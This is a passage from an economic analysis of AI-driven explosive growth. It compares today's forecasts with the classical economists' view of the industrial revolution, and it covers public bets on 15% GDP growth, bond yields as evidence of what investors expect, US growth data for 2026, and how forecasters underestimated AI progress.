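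### Whether economists knew the mechanism

The classical economists knew about coal, which supplied half of England's energy before Smith was born, but they had no reason to think of firewood, bread, hay and coal as sources of the same thing. Physicists did not establish that heat and motion were interchangeable forms of energy until the 1840s. Ricardo could see that a coal-fired pump was useful without seeing that coal might ease the limits that land placed on the whole economy.

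Today's economists have had a model of how AI could cause explosive growth since Hanson's in 2001, and several sceptics have written equations for the same mechanism. They therefore can't be wrong in quite the way Ricardo was. If explosive growth does come, they will more likely have underestimated how soon, or how cheaply, machines would do the remaining human tasks.

### Whether the evidence was visible

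Energy use would have been a better early sign of the industrial revolution than national output, had anyone been able to measure it. Growth in energy use rose from 0.6 percent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to 1.6 percent in the second half, while growth in output per person barely changed. The two series aren't directly comparable, because total energy use also reflects population growth.

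This part of the comparison helps people who expect explosive growth, because it shows that ordinary GDP figures do not prove that nothing important is happening, and that fast progress in one industry can precede a wider change by decades. But it does not show them how to tell an industry that will be followed by wider change from one that will remain an exception. Cotton and computers both improved extraordinarily fast, but only cotton was followed by a lasting rise in the leading economy's growth rate.

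Modern economists also have much better data. Ricardo could not have detected an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth, but if growth reached 15 percent now, American statisticians would report it within months.

### Whether their theories allowed it

Wrigley, quoted by McCloskey, wrote that the classical economists' view of development ruled out an industrial revolution "as a possibility". This slightly overstates Mill's view but is fair to the theory they shared. Inventions could delay the stationary state, but the theory had no mechanism that would keep them arriving fast enough to prevent it.

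Current growth theory has no such rule. Sceptics such as Moll and Imas, or Jones and Tonetti, are therefore disputing how much AI will raise growth and when, so the comparison with the classical economists fits them poorly.

Long-range projections of world output that assume steady technological progress exclude explosive growth from the start, just as Ricardo's theory excluded permanent growth. The difference is that modern economists know they have made this assumption and could change it.

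### How large and fast the change was

British economic growth per person rose from about 0.3 percent a year in the early eighteenth century to 1.6 percent in 1850–70. This roughly fivefold increase took about a century and added little more than one percentage point to annual growth. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, describes the pace of change between 1600 and 1850 as "more often measured than hectic".

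Explosive growth would be a much sharper acceleration than the industrial revolution. People in Britain became sixteen times richer over three centuries. At 15 percent growth a year, the same gain would take 20 years, and at 30 percent it would take less than 11. According to Davidson, the last tenfold rise in the world's growth rate took a few hundred years, whereas in many forecasts the next one happens within decades.

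Britain's industrial revolution is weak evidence against scepticism about explosive growth in the short term. Someone who predicted in 1776 that people would be only slightly richer in 1800 would have been correct. The classical economists were wrong about the following century, because small differences in growth compounded. Their error is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of 2 percent growth until 2100, but it has much less bearing on whether growth will reach 15 percent by 2033.

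The slow pace also gave economists many chances to correct themselves, but Mill still believed in the stationary state after fifty years of rising incomes. If economists can hold on to a theory of limits for that long after conditions change, their agreement today is less reassuring. However, a change as fast as the one now forecast would contradict a sceptic's prediction much more quickly and obviously.

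### Whether they had heard the forecast and rejected it

Nobody seems to have forecast modern growth before Adam Smith published The Wealth of Nations in 1776, so he had no such forecast to dismiss. Malthus had that chance in his 1798 essay, whose full title refers to the "speculations" of William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet. Both men expected human life to keep improving without a foreseeable end. In 1793, Godwin had even suggested that a plough might one day work a field without supervision.

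Malthus rejected these ideas because he thought any abundance would lead people to have more children until it was gone. His argument had good historical support, but it failed because food production grew faster than he thought possible and, later in the nineteenth century, richer families began having fewer children. Godwin was right about machines, but self-steering farm machinery took around two centuries to arrive.

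In an 1845 passage that McCloskey quotes, Mill mentioned people who "prophesied advancements in physical knowledge and mechanical art" great enough to change the basic conditions of life. He thought their hopes less plausible than a modest improvement through smaller families.

Malthus is the closest parallel to the economists who have argued against explosive growth. Like them, he named a bottleneck and gave reasons to think it would last. His example shows that careful engagement does not guarantee a good forecast. It does not support the cruder charge that economists refuse to consider unfamiliar ideas, because Malthus wrote a book examining such ideas.

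### How people use the comparison in the AI debate

Advocates of explosive growth usually cite the industrial revolution to show that growth can accelerate, not that economists failed to foresee it. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu pointed to the industrial revolution and the spread of farming, and called accelerations of this size "something of a historical norm". Davidson comes closer to criticizing economists' foresight when he imagines an economist in 1600 who calls 3 percent growth crazy.

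Clancy granted that past accelerations in growth give explosive growth some chance of happening, but said few people think a sudden influx of intelligence caused any of those accelerations. He also repeated the familiar point that electricity and computers had not visibly changed American growth.

Clancy's first objection is weaker than it looks, because coal mattered in Wrigley's account for replacing an input people could not increase. AI could do that too, even though it is a completely different technology. His second objection is stronger on the same account. Electricity and computers replaced many kinds of work but left the economy dependent on human labour, so they were not equivalent to coal. Whether AI is equivalent depends on how much human work it can eventually do, which we can't determine from the history of coal.

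McCloskey, writing in 2009 and not about AI, makes the charge against economists most directly. She thinks many of them still believe they have a complete theory of the economy and so overlook innovation. But her criticism also counts against the forecasters. If innovation is as unpredictable as she says, a model that yields 30 percent growth deserves little more trust than one that yields 2 percent.

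### What one case can show

People remember the classical economists because their mistake was so large. A fair test would also include forecasts of limits that turned out to be right. Smith correctly expected Dutch growth to stall, as it did for most of the eighteenth century. William Stanley Jevons was also wrong when he warned in 1865 that increasingly expensive coal would end Britain's industrial progress. People later turned to oil, gas and other sources of energy. Three forecasts are too few to give a success rate, especially when historians choose them knowing what happened.

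One case is enough to refute the claim that an acceleration would be obvious to the leading economists of the time. To illustrate how much this matters with invented but reasonable numbers, suppose someone gives explosive growth a 10 percent chance before learning what economists think. This person believes that most economists would doubt it in 95 percent of cases where it was not coming and in 60 percent of cases where it was. Learning that most economists do doubt it should then lower the estimate to 6.6 percent. If the classical example persuades this person to raise the 60 percent figure to 90 percent, the estimate should fall only to 9.5 percent.

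The example can therefore cancel most of the effect of economists' doubt on the estimate, but it can't raise the estimate above the original 10 percent. If economists doubt every acceleration, whether or not it is real, their doubt is not evidence that one is coming.

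## Bets, interest rates and growth so far

People who answer a survey lose no money if their growth forecasts are wrong. A few economists and AI researchers have therefore bet on theirs, and bond investors also lose money if they misjudge future growth. GDP figures up to late 2026 show whether growth has sped up yet.

### The August 2026 bet

Moll proposed a bet on X on 14 August 2026, and within two days he and four others had agreed on three separate bets, each at four to one:

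| Expects fast growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises 15 percent above its earlier peak within a single year. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the losers pay as soon as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a qualifying figure, and later revisions don't change the result. If the first figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they wait for BEA's third estimate. The stakes rise with consumer prices. Nobody has put money in escrow, so each person relies on the others' reputations. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

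EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) summarises a November post by the economist Arnold Kling, who wrote that Moll could lose $80,000 or gain $20,000, twice the August amounts. Kling listed Dwarkesh Patel as joining MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson as joining Moll's. Hanson's position is consistent with the 2001 model, which described how machines could affect growth but gave no date.

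At these odds, an economist who gave fast growth a 1 percent chance would expect to gain $9,500 by taking Moll's original side of the bet. But the bet requires someone willing to take the fast-growth side, and in August only three people staked money, $60,000 in total. The economist who posted the terms on Marginal Revolution sided with Moll and thought both sides were sincere.

Another sceptic, the writer Freddie deBoer, offered to bet that the economy would stay basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). He could lose that bet if AI caused mass unemployment without raising growth much.

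### Barnett's bets on 2043

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize with Erdil and Besiroglu, made two longer bets in 2023. Both concern a 30 percent rise above the previous yearly peak by 1 January 2043:

| Opponent | What has to rise by 30 percent | Barnett's stake | Opponent's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Sanders | World output or world energy use | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Bryan Caplan | World output | $500 | $2,000 |

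Under the energy condition, Barnett could beat Sanders even if GDP statistics missed explosive industrial growth. The stakes in both bets are the value of shares bought in July 2023. Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, explains in the Bet On It post *Explosive Growth Bet* that if Barnett were right, $2,000 would be a trivial sum by 2043.

Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones, to prevent such growth. He asks how output could more than double in a year when building permits take a decade. But Barnett needs only 30 percent growth to win their bet. Slow permits in some countries would also matter less if others built faster.

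### Why the odds are a poor guide to beliefs

The four-to-one odds imply only that MacAskill's side puts the chance of fast growth above 20 percent and Moll's side puts it below. Even that holds only if money is worth the same to them whoever wins.

A dollar is usually worth less to someone who is richer. Suppose a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. If fast growth made that person k times as rich as ordinary growth would, a four-to-one bet would break even for them at a probability of k/(k + 4):

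| Wealth under fast growth, compared with ordinary growth | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Half as much, for example after losing a job to AI | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| 1.3 times | 25% |
| Twice as much | 33% |
| Ten times as much | 71% |

Someone who expected fast growth to make them ten times richer would need to think it at least 71 percent likely before betting on it at these odds. By the same reasoning, someone could bet against fast growth while thinking it more likely than not, because if they lost, they would be rich enough that paying $40,000 would hardly hurt. This does not describe Moll, who considers double-digit growth by 2033 extremely unlikely.

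The distortion may be modest for the August bet, because the first year of 15 percent growth could come before people are much richer. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI has raised GDP by only about a third at that point. But people who expect the boom to continue might already value money less, while people who have lost their jobs might value it more. MacAskill's calculation depends instead on how useful a donation to AI safety would be by then.

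Barnett's method removes some of the distortion. If the winner's wealth rises with the stock market, a stake in shares stays the same fraction of it, and the break-even probability returns to 20 percent. The August stakes rise only with consumer prices.

People also bet to gain attention and to show that they mean what they say, and the sums may be small for them. Someone who expects either explosive growth or catastrophe has less reason to bet, because nobody can collect if advanced AI destroys civilisation.

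### The interest-rate test

Investors have far more money in bonds than anyone has staked on these bets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using interest rates to test whether investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and would rather borrow and spend now, which pushes interest rates up.

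In the simplest model, the relation is

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is impatience, and g is expected growth in consumption. The symbol σ now measures how willing people are to let consumption vary over time, not how easily tasks replace one another. If impatience is 1 percent and the coefficient on growth, 1/σ, is 1, expected growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 20 percent implies a rate of 21 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent.

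Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, so the coefficient could be from 0.5 to 5. Even at 0.5, expected growth of 20 percent implies a real interest rate of 11 percent.

Returns on machines lead to a similar conclusion. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model that gives 13 percent growth, machines earn 28 percent a year after depreciation. Nobody would lend at 3 percent if they could buy such machines instead.

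Actual rates are far below these levels. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That yield implies expected growth of about 1.9 percent a year over the decade, assuming impatience of 1 percent and a coefficient of 1.

Investors could still give explosive growth a fair chance, however. Suppose they consider two possible futures, one with growth of 2 percent for ten years and one with growth of 2 percent for seven years and then 30 percent for three. The same model, with growth treated as continuous, gives these ten-year real yields:

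| Chance investors give to three years of 30% growth | Real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% |

A 20 percent chance adds only 1.2 percentage points, because investors care most about having money in the scenario where they are poorer. The current yield is therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth before 2036 likely, but much weaker evidence that they rule it out. It is almost no evidence of what they expect after 2036.

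Real yields have also been rising. Ordinary ten-year yields rose by 0.9 percentage points over the past year, and Vizer (2026), in *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, attributes the entire increase to the real yield. In September, the economist Menzie Chinn (2026) found a similar pattern in *Is It Real?*, which compared yields with their level in late February. If growing expectations of the same three-year explosion caused the whole increase, investors would have raised its probability from zero to about 15 percent.

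The rise in real yields has more ordinary explanations. Investors in early December expected the US central bank to raise interest rates, and companies building data centres were competing with other borrowers for money. Chow and colleagues warn that rates set above their natural level reduce growth in the short run, so a rise in real yields doesn't always mean investors have become more optimistic.

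### How reliable the test is

Chow and colleagues tested the relation using inflation-linked bonds, which pay investors a return on top of inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The data begin between 1985 and 1999, so many of these periods overlap and there are few independent observations. The three economists also used professional forecasts from 89 countries and found that real rates rose when forecasters expected faster growth.

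That is good evidence for the effect at ordinary growth rates. But expected growth did not reach 20 or 30 percent in any of these countries, so estimates of the effect's size at those rates come from theory.

Several plausible changes to the theory would weaken the link between growth and interest rates. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. New goods could have the same effect by keeping extra money useful as people get richer. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which would lower interest rates even as average growth rises.

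The test also requires some investors to have considered explosive growth, even if households haven't. If investors assume, as many economists do, that growth will stay near 2 percent, bond yields will reflect that assumption and can't provide independent support for it.

People who think investors are wrong can profit by betting that bond prices will fall. If real yields rose from 2.9 to 6.3 percent, a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end would lose more than a quarter of its value. Someone betting against bonds would collect as soon as other investors changed their minds, possibly years before growth made the money less useful. This makes low yields harder for optimists to dismiss than the odds on a private bet. However, people who make this bet can lose money while waiting, especially if the growth comes later than they expected.

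Fear that AI will kill everyone would also raise interest rates, since people would see less point in saving. High real interest rates would therefore not show whether investors expected explosive growth or extinction, but low rates are evidence that they expect neither. Stock prices are even less useful as evidence, because explosive growth would raise future profits but also the interest rates that investors use to discount them.

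### Growth and productivity to late 2026

Growth sped up in the third quarter of 2026. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), real GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, nearly a percentage point more than BEA had first estimated. The earlier rates in this table come from Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, and from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026):

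| Quarter | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 0.2% |
| January to March 2026 | 2.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 2.2% |
| July to September 2026 | 4.3% |

The four rates average 2.2 percent, so the economy grew about as fast as usual over the year. Even the best quarter was far below the 15 percent that MacAskill's side needs over a full year.

Productivity, measured as output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter but was only 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The annual figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* was the first estimate. A gain of 2.4 percent is healthy but not unusual. It also doesn't show that AI made people better at their work, because output per hour rises whenever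 workers get more equipment of any kind.

AI investment probably accounts for much of the growth. Business Today estimated that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026, according to EconoTimes. That would be about three fifths of the total. But the estimate came out before BEA raised its third-quarter figure, and it may overstate the contribution if it doesn't subtract imported chips and servers. Some of the money and workers would have gone into other projects without the AI boom.

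Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is rising, so if companies spent the same amount on data centres every year, that spending would add nothing further. For AI investment alone to add 10 percentage points to growth in a year, it would have to rise by about $3 trillion. The investment boom can therefore explain a year of strong growth, but explosive growth would also require large gains from using the data centres.

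None of this yet refutes the forecasts of explosive growth. Most of them concern the 2030s or later, though growth data will soon provide a clear test of Musk's forecast and GATE's default simulation for 2027.

### What forecasters got wrong about AI

AI itself has advanced much faster than most people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

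| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
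| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different set of forecasts, which were more accurate. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The median was also fairly close on two other tests, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. "Almost everyone" is therefore too strong, although the larger errors in both comparisons were underestimates.

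Todd and most other forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none have appeared, so their forecasts about growth were right.

### Whether those errors count against growth forecasts

How much errors about AI matter depends on why someone doubted explosive growth. They matter a great deal for people like the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament. Suppose recent progress persuaded those forecasters to raise their median probability of artificial general intelligence by 2070 from 13 to 60 percent. If their probability of growth above 15 percent rose in proportion, it would go from about 4 to 18 percent.

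Most of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected fairly ordinary growth even with rapid AI progress. Caplan similarly expected bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth even if he was wrong about the technology. When he agreed to the bet on growth, he had already admitted that Barnett would probably win an earlier bet between them about AI.

Revenue is more closely tied to growth than test scores are, because customers pay only for AI they expect to find useful. But $100 billion is about a third of one percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. To raise GDP by 15 percent in a year, AI would have to add about $4.5 trillion. If revenue doubled every year from July 2026, its annual increase would first exceed that amount in the year to July 2033, just before the August bet ends. By then revenue would have passed $12 trillion, an extraordinary share of all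 spending, and much of it might replace spending on other goods. However, customers may gain far more from AI than they pay for it.

AI has progressed surprisingly fast while economic growth has stayed ordinary, which gives each side some support. Todd had expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close to that score more than three years early. Anyone who thought growth would speed up within a few years of such abilities should now expect that sooner. But GDP has grown only 2.2 percent over the past year, so people who expected AI this capable to transform the economy immediately should lower their estimates of its effect.

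The forecasters' errors also show that people who rely on slow past trends can miss a sharp change, which is a reason to be less confident in their growth forecasts when those rely on past trends too. The reason would be stronger if the optimists about AI had also made better GDP forecasts, but both groups expected ordinary growth up to now.
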